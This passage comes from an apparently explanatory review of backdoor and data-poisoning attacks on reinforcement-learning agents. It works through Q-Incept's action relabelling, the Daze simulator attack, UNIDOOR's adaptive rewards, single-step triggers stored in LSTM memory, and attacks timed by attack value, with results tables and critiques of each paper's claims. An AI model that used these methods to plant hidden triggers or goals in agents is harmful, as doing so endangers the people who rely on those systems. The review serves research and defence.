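Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much this matters with a very small example. The agent has two actions in the starting state. The target action ends the episode with a reward of 0. The other action also pays nothing at first, but then earns 1 on every later step, which is worth

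$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 99. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker has to stay within that range. In the triggered state, the attacker can give a reward of at most 1 for the target action and at least 0 for the other one. Because 1 is less than 99, the agent ignores the trigger. An attacker without this limit would need a bonus of more than 99, and the required bonus grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

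Forcing the agent to take the target action during training doesn't help either. The agent tries the action more often, but the episode still ends, and the agent still learns that the action is worth 1. If anything, the extra tries give it more evidence that the action is a bad idea.

The attacker gets around the limit by changing which action gets the credit. After an episode, the attacker takes the stored record of a step that went well, adds the trigger to the observation, and replaces the action the agent took with the target action. The good outcome stays in the record, so the agent learns to associate it with the target action. At the red light, the car braked and crossed safely on green, but the altered record shows that it saw the trigger and drove on, so it learns that driving on was the right decision. Rathbun and colleagues call this "inception" because it plants a false memory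 of what the agent did.

In the small example, the target action now appears to lead to the same future as the good action, and the attacker can still add the permitted bonus of 1:

$$Q(\text{target action}) = 1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 100, \qquad Q(\text{other action}) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 99$$

The target action is better by 1 for any value of $\gamma$. Inception reduces the right side of the opening inequality to zero, so even a small difference in reward is enough to make the target action the better choice.

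Rathbun and colleagues proved two theorems for this construction that parallel those for SleeperNets. First, the target action is the best one in every triggered state. Second, a policy is optimal in the normal states of the altered task exactly when it is optimal in the original task. The second theorem is harder to prove because a policy's values in the two tasks no longer always match. A poor policy has a higher value in the altered task, since the target action gives it the outcome of a good action. An optimal policy gains nothing this way, so its two values are equal.

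In the theory behind the Q-Incept attack, the environment responds to the target action as if the agent had chosen well. But in practice the attacker only edits records, and has to estimate which steps went well using a second learner trained on the agent's experience. The attack therefore depends on how accurate those estimates are.

In the experiments, every attack had to keep its rewards within the range the attacker had seen so far. The figures are attack success rates averaged over five training runs.

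| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

The limit on rewards makes a large difference. Without it, SleeperNets and the fixed-reward attack reached 100% and 98.4% in Q*bert at a tenth of the poisoning rate. Breakout is again the exception. Rathbun and colleagues point out that a Breakout player can often stand still for several steps without consequence, while a frog that moves down at the wrong moment may lose immediately.

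The older attacks sometimes did worse with more poisoning. In Frogger, SleeperNets succeeded 45.9% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and never at 0.3%. Rathbun and colleagues do not explain the drop. The extra poisoned steps, whose rewards were capped, may have mainly taught the agent that the target action tends to end badly.

Q-Incept is not fully reliable at lower poisoning rates. At 0.1%, its success rate in Pacman averaged 60.1% with a standard deviation of 46.1 points, which suggests that it worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others. On CAGE-2, halving the poisoning rate reduced its success rate to 30.6%. But the attack's success clearly comes mostly from relabelling actions. A version without relabelling stayed below 5% on CAGE-2 at the full poisoning rate.

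### Leaving the rewards alone

An attacker can also make the alternatives worse without any control over rewards. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who supplies the simulator in which an agent trains. This attacker controls what happens after each action but neither sees nor sets the rewards, which the user often computes separately.

The Daze attack relies on the fact that acting at random is a bad strategy in almost any task. If the agent sees the trigger and takes the target action, the simulator continues as if the trigger had never appeared, so the target action has no consequences. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a while. The user's own reward function scores the results, and the agent learns that ignoring the trigger lowers its reward. If the car brakes at the red light,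 for example, its pedals and steering behave erratically for the next few moments.

The two theorems have the same form as before. An optimal policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and it is also optimal in the original task. Both theorems hold if random behaviour is never part of an optimal policy. This condition excludes very few tasks, and Rathbun and colleagues argue that even tasks where every choice is equally good in some states should be vulnerable, because the agent will soon reach a state where its choice matters.

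On four Atari games, Daze had a success rate of 97.6 to 99.9%, close to that of attacks that control rewards. It did much better than those attacks when actions were continuous, such as the force applied at a robot's joints. On three simulated movement tasks, its success rate was 92.4 to 98.5%, compared with 0 to 7.5% for a version of SleeperNets adapted to continuous actions and 20.3 to 65.5% for a similar adaptation of the fixed-reward attack. The strong guarantees for SleeperNets did not carry over to this simple adaptation. An agent may rarely come close to a continuous target action by chance, which gives it few opportunities to discover the reward.

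### How much results vary between tasks

UNIDOOR, by Ma and colleagues, contains the broadest comparison of reward schemes. It first tested TrojDRL's fixed reward at different sizes on 38 backdoors across six control tasks, and no single size worked for all of them. A larger reward generally raised the attack success rate and lowered benign performance, the same trade-off as in the theory.

UNIDOOR treats the normal task and the backdoor as two tasks that one network has to learn together. During training, the attack monitors the agent's progress on both, raising the reward for the target action if the backdoor lags behind and lowering it if the normal task suffers. No theorem guarantees that this works, but the attacker doesn't have to find the right reward in advance. Ma and colleagues compared it with only the reward schemes of four earlier attacks, on 13 combinations of task and learning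 algorithm, so the results don't measure those attacks as a whole.

A selection of the results follows. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then benign performance, both in per cent.

| Task | TrojDRL's fixed reward, one backdoor | UNIDOOR, one backdoor | UNIDOOR, several backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 98.0 / 99.1 | 98.1 / 99.9 | 98.2 / 99.8 |
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 41.0 / 99.2 | 91.3 / 96.0 | 84.6 / 94.1 |
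| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 99.5 / 44.2 | 84.6 / 81.9 | 65.6 / 83.0 |
| Predator-prey (several agents, trained jointly) | 3.8 / 100 | 62.3 / 86.2 | 18.8 / 100 |
| WorldCom (several agents, trained separately) | 2.9 / 97.1 | 97.6 / 92.6 | 4.9 / 100 |
| Average of all 13 combinations | 57.6 / 90.8 | 85.0 / 93.9 | 67.7 / 95.6 |

The fixed reward is too weak for Lunar Lander, where the agent mostly ignores the trigger, and too strong for Hopper, where the backdoor works but the robot can barely do its job. UNIDOOR strikes a better balance between attack success and normal performance in both tasks.

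The multi-agent results do not support the word "universal" in the title of the UNIDOOR paper. In WorldCom, a game with several interacting agents, UNIDOOR's success rate fell from 97.6% with one backdoor to 4.9% with several. In Predator-prey with joint training, it fell from 62.3% to 18.8%. With several backdoors, the other four schemes did even worse in these two settings, with success rates between 0.3% and 4.6%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the rates fall because an agent with several backdoors has to remember more links between triggers and actions from the same amount of poisoned data. They acknowledge much room for improvement with several backdoors, several agents or many continuous actions.

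Continuous actions again made the attack harder. UNIDOOR, like Q-Incept, alters some of the recorded actions as well as the rewards. When it altered only the rewards, its success rate fell from 88.8% to 42.1% on three simulated robot tasks but hardly changed on the six simpler control tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely an agent tries the target action by chance when actions are continuous. Their success rates for the fixed reward also differ greatly from those in Rathbun and colleagues' simulator study. On Half Cheetah, a running robot, the rates were 95.2% and 20.3% respectively. The two teams used different simulators and adapted the attack to continuous actions in different ways, so neither figure should be taken to represent the method in general.

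An attack's success can depend as much on the learning algorithm as on the task. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested TrojDRL on Lunar Lander agents trained with three common algorithms, and its success rate was 34% with PPO, 13% with TRPO and 4% with A2C. The PPO figure is close to the 41% in the UNIDOOR comparison, which also used PPO. Most of the results in this section come from agents trained with PPO, and they may overstate how well the attacks work on agents trained in other ways.

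It also matters when the attacker adds the backdoor, because a network that has already learned a task is less able to learn new things, a problem known as loss of plasticity. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran 14,664 experiments with four attacks, including TrojDRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR, on nine tasks. When they added the backdoor to a fully trained agent, the attacks' average success rate on robot tasks was only 17.8%.

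They also tested seven techniques that developers use to keep networks able to learn. Most made backdoors less effective in trained agents. For instance, limiting the size of the network's weights lowered the success rate by 17% on average. One technique, sharpness-aware minimisation, instead raised the success rate on robot tasks from 17.8% to 32.6%. Developers choose these techniques for reasons unrelated to security, so two agents trained for the same job may differ considerably in how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor.

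## How can a trigger change the goal an agent pursues?

A trigger can also change the goal an agent pursues. In a policy-level backdoor, the attacker picks the new goal and the agent works out the individual actions. Ma and colleagues did not test the example of a car that drives to a hospital instead of a school, but it suggests why such an attack could be hard to notice. The car goes to the wrong destination but still stays in its lane and stops at red lights.

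The attacker brings this about by changing which rewards count after the trigger. Let $r^{\text{usr}}$ be the user's reward and $r^{\text{adv}}$ the attacker's. If the trigger appears at step $\tau$, the attacker wants the agent to maximise

$$\sum_{t\le\tau}\gamma^t r^{\text{usr}}_t \;+\; \sum_{t>\tau}\gamma^t r^{\text{adv}}_t$$

and if no trigger appears, the user's rewards count throughout. An action-level attacker has to make one action worth more than the later reward it costs. Here the attacker replaces the later rewards as well, so there is nothing to outweigh. Once the trigger has appeared, the road to the hospital has the higher value at every junction, including junctions the attacker never thought about. In return, the network has to learn two complete tasks instead of one task and one reflex.

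### Why the change can outlast the signal

An attacker would rather show the trigger briefly, because a signal that stays in view is easier to spot. But a policy that uses only the current observation cannot respond to a signal that has disappeared. Suppose two cars reach the same junction with identical camera images, but one passed the trigger a minute ago. Without memory, the policy gives both cars the same action probabilities, so it cannot use the trigger to send one to the school and the other to the hospital.

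Recurrent networks solve this by carrying an internal state from one step to the next. Yang and colleagues used a common type, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which updates each of its memory cells by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is new information, and $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. The cell keeps a fraction $f_t$ of its old value and adds a fraction $i_t$ of the new information. If the trigger moves a cell to an unusual value, the cell keeps that value while $f_t$ stays near 1 and $i_t$ stays near 0. How long the value lasts depends heavily on $f_t$. With no new input, 37% of it remains after 100 steps if $f_t = 0.99$, but almost none remains if $f_t = 0.9$.

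Yang and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world. The agent starts at the bottom and has to reach the user's destination in the top right corner without falling into randomly placed holes. It sees only the cells around it. In some training episodes, the trigger appears in the agent's view for a single step, and from then on the agent is rewarded for reaching the attacker's destination in the top left corner instead. Arriving at the wrong destination brings the same penalty as falling into a hole.

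They trained one agent with the backdoor and one without, using the same architecture and 17×17 grids with 30 holes. Over 1,000 trials on such grids with no trigger, the success rates were 94.8% and 93.4%. The paper attributes both figures to the backdoored agent, but one must belong to the clean agent. A 1.4-point gap could easily arise by chance in a test of this size, so the test would not have exposed the backdoor.

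The differences were larger on other grids. The table lists selected success rates in per cent, where success with the trigger means reaching the attacker's destination.

| Grid (holes) | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 (7) | 92.8 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
| 11×11 (22) | 85.6 | 93.9 | 70.1 |
| 15×15 (15) | 98.6 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| 19×19 (38) | 95.2 | 93.7 | 92.3 |
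| 23×23 (0) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 27×27 (27) | 99.8 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

On the larger grids, a signal lasting one step redirected the agent in more than 90% of trials. It worked much less well on the smallest grid with holes, possibly because the network's memory had not settled by the time the trigger appeared. On 27×27 grids, the backdoored agent reached the user's destination about 20 percentage points less often than the clean one, a drop that testing at the training size would not have revealed.

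On the empty 23×23 grid, the backdoored agent always went to the attacker's destination without having seen a trigger. All trials on an empty grid are identical, so the agent either always succeeds or always fails. Yang and colleagues found that a sequence of ordinary observations had shifted the same memory cells that normally respond to the trigger. They also saw an agent that had seen the trigger stop pursuing the attacker's goal partway. An attacker could make accidental activation rarer by making the backdoor less sensitive, but the backdoor would then miss some real triggers.

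To find where the network stored the goal, Yang and colleagues compared memory cells over 350 runs with the trigger and 350 without. In both agents, some cells reacted briefly to the trigger and others did not react. Only the backdoored agent had cells that moved to a new value and stayed there. When the researchers changed such cells by hand, they could switch the agent from either destination to the other, and it still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that the network stored its goal in a few cells, largely separate from its navigation skill.

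The paper also suggests that a single camera frame could permanently change a car's behaviour, but its experiments cover much shorter periods, since even the largest grid takes only a few dozen moves to cross.

### Losing on an opponent's signal

Yang and colleagues changed the agent's observation directly. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who cannot do this and instead plays against the victim, using a short series of legal moves as the trigger. By analogy, an attacker can drive a car into another car's camera view but cannot remove a landmark from it.

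The hidden objective is to lose as fast as possible, because the victim's memory of the trigger fades. Wang and colleagues estimated that an LSTM can usefully remember hundreds of steps at most. A policy trained to fail quickly lost in 12 to 51% fewer steps than one that stood still, partly because a motionless body can block the opponent's path. They then recorded games in which the victim played to win until the trigger appeared and to lose afterwards, and trained one recurrent network to imitate both behaviors.

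They tested the attack in three games with simulated bodies. In Run to Goal, two four-legged "ants" or two humanoids race to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, each player tries to make the other fall after touching it. The figures are the percentages of games the victim won, tied and lost.

| Game | No signal (win / tie / loss) | Signal (win / tie / loss) |
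|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 49.9 / 5.1 / 45.0 | 23.8 / 2.4 / 73.8 |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 47.1 / 0.7 / 52.2 | 9.9 / 69.3 / 20.8 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9 / 0 / 50.1 | 17.0 / 0 / 83.0 |
| Sumo | 28.1 / 42.2 / 29.7 | 10.9 / 54.7 / 34.4 |

The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 points, but the victim did not always lose more often. The paper reports that losses rose by 4 to 33%, which is true in only three of the four settings. In Run to Goal with humanoids, the signal reliably stopped the victim from winning, but most games ended in a tie and the victim's losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%.

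The results have two further weaknesses. In Sumo, the backdoored agent won 28.1% of games without the signal, compared with 35.5% for a clean agent, and a user who ran 1,000 games would probably notice the gap. Wang and colleagues also did not report how a clean agent fares against an opponent that gives the signal, which matters because an opponent's odd behaviour can make even an agent with no backdoor play badly. Ma and colleagues mention that researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs this way.

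A longer signal generally worked better. The ant won 40.9% of its games when the signal lasted 5 steps and 5.0% when it lasted 100. In both humanoid racing and You Shall Not Pass, the victim never won once the signal lasted 30 steps or more. In Sumo, the win rate hardly changed beyond 10 steps, but ties turned into losses, which rose from 2.8% with the shortest signal to 36.8% with the longest. These figures are weaker evidence of memory than they seem, because most of the victim's games in a sample lasted 60 to 70 steps, so a long signal can fill much or all of a game and leave the victim little to remember.

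The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. In the ant race, the victim still won 44.2% of triggered games at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 26.0% at 40%. Further training on ordinary games weakened the backdoor in three of the four settings but did not remove it.

This work has shaped how researchers define a backdoored agent. *PolicyGuard* (2026) and *Plan2Cleanse*, two recent papers on defence, both describe one as a policy that wins combined with a policy that fails. Yang and colleagues use a broader definition, in which the second policy can pursue any objective the attacker can write as a reward.

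### One bad agent in a team

In a cooperative team, the hidden objective can be to make the other agents fail. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor in one member of a team fighting battles in the video game StarCraft and left its teammates clean. The trigger was an enemy unit moving in a particular way for a few steps. During training, the attacker rewarded the compromised agent for bringing its teammates closer to situations in which the team had failed and for changing the actions they would otherwise have taken.

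Across three maps and three learning algorithms, teams with a compromised member won 91 to 96% of battles without the signal and 0 to 18% with it. In recorded games, the compromised agent left the main fight but stayed in sight of its teammates, and some of them followed it into bad positions. The teams had between three and eight members, so the results don't show whether one compromised agent could make a much larger team lose.

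*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes an attack in which several malicious agents each carry part of a backdoor in their policies. A benign agent that learns from all of them acquires the whole backdoor.

### Good enough for the owner

All these attackers try to keep the agent's normal behaviour as close as possible to that of a clean agent. Wei, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, drop this requirement. They point out that a user who tests an agent by its score will accept any policy that scores well enough. Let $V_0$ be the owner's expected return, $V_0^*$ the highest return that any policy can achieve, and $V_1$ the attacker's expected return. The attacker chooses a policy $\pi^\dagger$ and a trigger $\kappa$ to solve

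$$\max_{\pi^\dagger,\,\kappa} \; V_1(\pi^\dagger,\kappa) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_0(\pi^\dagger) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,V_0^*$$

The constraint applies when the trigger is inactive. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the policy must earn at least 80% of the best possible return, but the attacker can choose how it does so.

The trigger in this formulation is a change in how the environment responds to the agent's actions, such as a motor that runs slightly out of step. The attacker keeps track of recent, incomplete observations of the agent and uses them to decide when to interfere, so the trigger has memory even though the policy does not. Wei and colleagues treat the policy and the trigger as two players in a game who share the attacker's return, and they improve both together. The attacker needs a simulator of the environment but not the equations that describe how it works.

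One experiment tested the attack on a simulated robot in a 6×6 grid, where a valuable target is worth 20, a lesser target 2 and a trap −10. The robot normally moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to either side 10% of the time each. The attacker can stop the slipping or raise it to 30% on each side. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the robot's expected return was 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it.

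With $\varepsilon = 0$, the policy had to be optimal, and interference still lowered its return to 7.67. Much of the damage therefore came from the slipping alone, which would also harm a robot without a backdoor. Allowing the policy to be up to 20% worse lowered the triggered return by another 6.4 points, and this further drop is a better measure of the backdoor's effect.

In another test, the attacker wanted the robot to reach the lesser target or a trap. The owner's return fell to −1.40, while the attacker's return was 4.73. Reaching the lesser target was worth 20 to the attacker, so the attacker was far from fully controlling where the robot went.

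The trigger is also less subtle than Wei and colleagues say. They require every change in a transition probability to be small, at most 0.2 in this experiment. Each sideways slip meets that limit, but the chance of moving as intended drops from 80% to 40%, a change of 0.4. An operator who tracked how often the robot obeyed its commands would notice this quickly.

The formulation still exposes a weakness in judging an agent by its score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car can take a main road worth 10 or a riverside road worth 9.6, and the buyer accepts anything within 5% of the best score. Both roads pass. If the steering starts to slip, the main road is still worth 9, but the riverside road is worth −20 because the car ends up in the water. A passing score limits the buyer's loss only under the test conditions. The buyer would learn more by varying those conditions and investigating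 why the car chooses the riverside road.

### Do the two kinds of backdoor differ as claimed?

Ma and colleagues argue that action-level backdoors are the greater threat because they are more precise and more flexible.

| | Policy-level | Action-level |
|---|---|---|
| Control over actions | Imprecise | Precise |
| Network | Needs memory | Any |
| New objective | Needs retraining | Needs only a new pattern of triggers |
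| Control of training | Necessary | Unnecessary |

Ma and colleagues are right that the attacker, who deliberately leaves individual actions to the agent, lacks precise control over them. But two attacks contradict their claim that the attacker cannot control how long the backdoor stays active. Fang and colleagues trained their agent to misbehave for a set number of steps after the signal. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also lets the attacker choose the duration, but only up to 10 steps, because a longer memory would need a larger network and more training. Yang and colleagues proposed a second signal that returns the agent to normal.

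An attacker who cares about where the agent ends up may not need precise control over its actions. After a one-step signal, Yang and colleagues' agent found its own way around the holes to the attacker's corner. It is more serious that the backdoor can activate by accident, as on the empty grid, or produce a tie when the attacker wanted a win.

An agent needs memory only if the trigger disappears before the agent has finished acting on it. Yang et al. and Wang et al. needed recurrent networks for this reason. Wei et al. did not, because their attacker remembers what has happened and keeps interfering. A trigger that stayed in view would also work without memory, but it would be easier to notice.

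The claim about retraining is better supported. An attacker who has trained a car to go to the hospital cannot later send it to a supermarket. Yang and colleagues allow for more than two policies in one network, but the attacker would have to choose every destination in advance. It is less clear whether an action-level attacker can pick new destinations after training. Ma and colleagues say that repeated triggers could steer the car anywhere, and Dai and colleagues argue the same, but neither team steered an agent to a new destination. They measured only how far performance fell under repeated triggers.

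The comparison is weakest on control of training. In the papers by Yang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues, the attacker supplies the finished policy, which fits the claim that policy-level attacks need this control. But Ma and colleagues also class BAFFLE, which poisons a recorded dataset, as policy-level, so policy-level attacks don't always need control of training. Some action-level attacks do need it, since Dai and colleagues' attacker has to change the weights of a trained model. The comparison also leaves out access after training, which a policy-level attacker can need less of. One brief signal may be enough to change the car's destination, whereas an action-level attacker has to reach the car's sensors again at every turn that matters.

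## How can single manipulated actions add up to multi-step manipulation?

An action-level backdoor controls one action at a time, but the effects can last much longer. A single wrong action can do irreversible damage, or it can lead the agent into unfamiliar situations where it makes further mistakes without any trigger. An attacker can also show the trigger repeatedly, or plant a backdoor that stays active for a while after the trigger has gone. Experiments show that attackers can wreck an agent's performance in these ways. Dai and colleagues and Ma and colleagues claim that repeated triggers could also steer a car to a chosen place, but supporting that claim requires evidence that the attacker can control where the car ends up.

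### One action at the wrong moment

Most moments are not worth attacking. In the Breakout example from *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023), stopping the paddle does harm only if the ball is too close for the paddle to catch up.

Cui and colleagues measure how much a state matters by its attack value, which is the cost of one forced action for an agent that otherwise follows the optimal policy:

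$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a^+)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for the normal task and $Q^*$ is its Q-function. Because $Q^*$ assumes optimal play from the next step on, the attack value includes only the loss that optimal play cannot recover. If the target action ends the episode, the agent loses everything it would have earned later. This loss was $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99, in the earlier example with bounded rewards.

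BadRL shows the trigger only in states with a high attack value. In the comparison, TrojDRL showed its trigger on consecutive steps until it had triggered twice as many steps as BadRL or the game ended. The figures below are percentages averaged over 150 games. Performance lost is measured relative to a normally trained agent.

| Game | Attack | States with trigger | Target action taken | Performance lost |
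|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | BadRL | 4.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Pong | TrojDRL | 12.5 | 99.4 | 87.8 |
| Breakout | BadRL | 0.5 | 100 | 84.9 |
| Breakout | TrojDRL | 1.0 | 26.8 | 3.1 |
| Q*bert | BadRL | 1.0 | 100 | 75.9 |
| Q*bert | TrojDRL | 2.0 | 35.3 | 5.4 |
| Space Invaders | BadRL | 4.9 | 100 | 76.1 |
| Space Invaders | TrojDRL | 8.6 | 15.9 | 32.6 |

Pong gives the clearest evidence that timing matters, because both attacks produced the target action almost every time. TrojDRL triggered the backdoor in more than twice the share of states but did less damage. In the other games, TrojDRL's backdoor usually failed. The experiment used poisoning rates of 0.002 to 0.003%, about a tenth of the rate in the original TrojDRL experiments, so the results for those games mainly show that TrojDRL needs more poisoned data.

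The results also show that the attack success rate is a poor measure of harm. Another version of BadRL, which produced the trigger differently, made the agent take the target action every time in Pong and Q*bert, but the agent's performance fell by only 59% and 58%, respectively. Cui and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should always report the lost reward alongside the success rate.

This evidence is for a handful of well-timed actions ruining a game, rather than a single action. In a Breakout game of 1,000 steps, 0.47% of the states is about five steps. One action would be enough in a task where a single error ends the episode, such as driving a car, where the error could cause a crash. But the attacker has to recognise the right moment and show the trigger then. Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker can estimate Q-values beforehand in a simulator of the environment.

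### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A wrong action can also do harm by putting the agent in a situation it has not learned to handle. Suppose a car has learned to drive by copying a careful driver who never left the lane. If the car drifts towards the verge, its training data has no examples of how to get back, so it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from the situations it was trained on.

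Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator in the states that the demonstrator visits. Let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. For an imitator $\pi$ and a demonstrator $\pi^*$,

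$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because a longer task gives the imitator more chances to make its first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil. In the worst case, the imitator never recovers and every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the expected loss in that case as a sum:

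$$T\varepsilon + (T-1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) + (T-2)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \dots + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{T-1}$$

Each term is the probability that the first mistake happens on a given step, multiplied by the number of steps that mistake spoils. With an error rate of 0.1%, the sum gives the following losses.

| Steps | Each mistake spoils one step | First mistake spoils all later steps | Upper bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
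|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If the agent never recovers, making the task ten times as long increases the loss about 75-fold. The loss cannot exceed $T$, so at 1,000 steps the bound already rules nothing out.

Most tasks are more forgiving. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a milder bound that takes recovery into account:

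$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\varepsilon$$

In this bound, $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the imitator visits. If the demonstrator can always recover with an added loss of at most 3, the loss over 1,000 steps at the same error rate is at most 3. To keep errors low in the states the imitator visits, Ross and colleagues let the imitator act, ask the demonstrator for the correct action in each of those states, and add the answers to the training data.

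$u$ is closely related to the attack value in BadRL. Both compare the best or demonstrated action with another one, assuming good behaviour afterwards. The attack value covers one state and one target action, while $u$ is the worst case over all states and actions. So if every error in a task is easy to repair, both chance mistakes and triggered actions can do little lasting damage.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* later proved that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can consult the demonstrator during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the growth is only linear if the demonstrator always chooses the same action in the same state, the learner uses one policy for all steps, and the set of policies it can learn includes the demonstrator's. If the learner may use an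 unrelated policy for each step, the growth is quadratic again. In their experiments with a walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not grow with the length of the task once they had adjusted for the size of the rewards.

Errors can compound much more severely when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task if the controlled system may be unstable. Longer demonstrations do not remove the problem.

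All these results concern ordinary mistakes. The error rate $\varepsilon$ in Ross and Bagnell's bound is measured on states that the demonstrator visits, and a trigger normally does not appear in those states, so an imitator with a backdoor can have a very low $\varepsilon$. The trigger lets the attacker turn an unlikely first mistake into a nearly certain one at a chosen moment. If that moment is step 21 of 100, the mistake can spoil at most 80 steps, and the actual number depends on whether the agent can recover. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has often practised recovering, because it makes many mistakes of its own during training.

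The bounds therefore explain how one triggered action could lead to a long failure, but they do not measure how often that happens. BadRL's results do not show this either, because they combine the loss caused directly by the triggered actions with the loss caused by later mistakes.

### Showing the trigger again and again

An attacker can keep the trigger present over multiple steps instead of relying on a single moment. Ma and colleagues did this with UNIDOOR on six simple control tasks, choosing target actions that would make the agent fail. Where the table gives two figures, they come from backdoors with opposite target actions.

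| Task | Measure | Normal | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Steps before the pole falls | 495.33 | 10.00 / 10.67 |
| Lunar Lander | Score | 238.46 | −859.24 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | Steps to finish | 113.67 | Never within 500 |
| MountainCar (driving up a steep hill) | Steps to finish | 127.00 | Never within 10,000 |
| Pendulum (balancing a pendulum upright) | Score | −160.47 | −1,370.29 / −1,235.02 |
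| Bipedal Walker (two-legged robot) | Score | 216.94 | −117.44 / −111.68 |

The drop is very large in every task, for simple physical reasons. A cart that always moves left cannot stay under its pole. A lander that keeps firing its main engine crashes as soon as it tilts. The car in MountainCar has to swing backwards to gather speed, so it gets stuck if it only accelerates forwards.

When the trigger is always present and the backdoor works, the agent mostly repeats the target action. A program that always pushed the cart left would drop the pole just as quickly. The experiment shows that the backdoor can override the agent for a whole episode, but the size of the loss mostly depends on how bad the repeated action is. In Pendulum, a random agent scored −1,377.00, slightly worse than either backdoored result. In Bipedal Walker, the backdoored agent did about as badly as a random one.

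Dai and colleagues varied how often the trigger appeared and how long it stayed. They tested TrojanTO and BAFFLE, an earlier attack that poisons recorded data. The figures show returns as a share of a clean agent's return.

| Trigger | TrojanTO | BAFFLE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.866 | 0.751 |
| Every 50 steps | 0.398 | 0.619 |
| Every 20 steps | 0.273 | 0.558 |
| Every 10 steps | 0.162 | 0.479 |
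| For 5 steps | 0.766 | 0.514 |
| For 10 steps | 0.018 | 0.558 |
| For 20 steps | 0.018 | 0.484 |

These results are better evidence of how single actions add up, because the agent was free to act normally most of the time when triggers were spaced out. Triggering one step in 50 cut TrojanTO's return by more than half. To see how rare triggers could have such a large effect, suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each triggered action has a 5% chance of making a robot fall. The robot's chance of falling at some point is 64% with a trigger every 50 steps and over 99% with one every 10 steps.

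The effect of duration is more abrupt. TrojanTO's agent kept most of its return when the trigger lasted 5 steps and almost none when it lasted 10. Perhaps the agent could recover from a brief disturbance but fell over during a longer one, though average returns cannot confirm this. Dai and colleagues describe TrojanTO's effect as catastrophic and BAFFLE's as moderate. These descriptions match every row of the table except the one for the shortest duration, where BAFFLE did more damage.

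### Acting on a trigger that has gone

A backdoor can make the agent keep taking the target action after the trigger disappears. The agent's behaviour then remains abnormal, unlike that of a car that has already left the road, which may still be in trouble after its policy has returned to normal.

Dai and colleagues tested this on sequence-model policies, which predict the next action from a window of recent observations, actions and the return still to be earned. A trigger stays in the window for some time, so the policy can respond to it without the recurrent memory that Yang and colleagues' agent needed. Dai and colleagues wanted a single triggered step to make the agent take the target action at that step and on a set number of later steps. Their scores are the harmonic mean of attack success and benign performance.

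| Further steps | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Walker2d (two-legged robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.965 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.954 | 0.928 |
| 15 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.973 |

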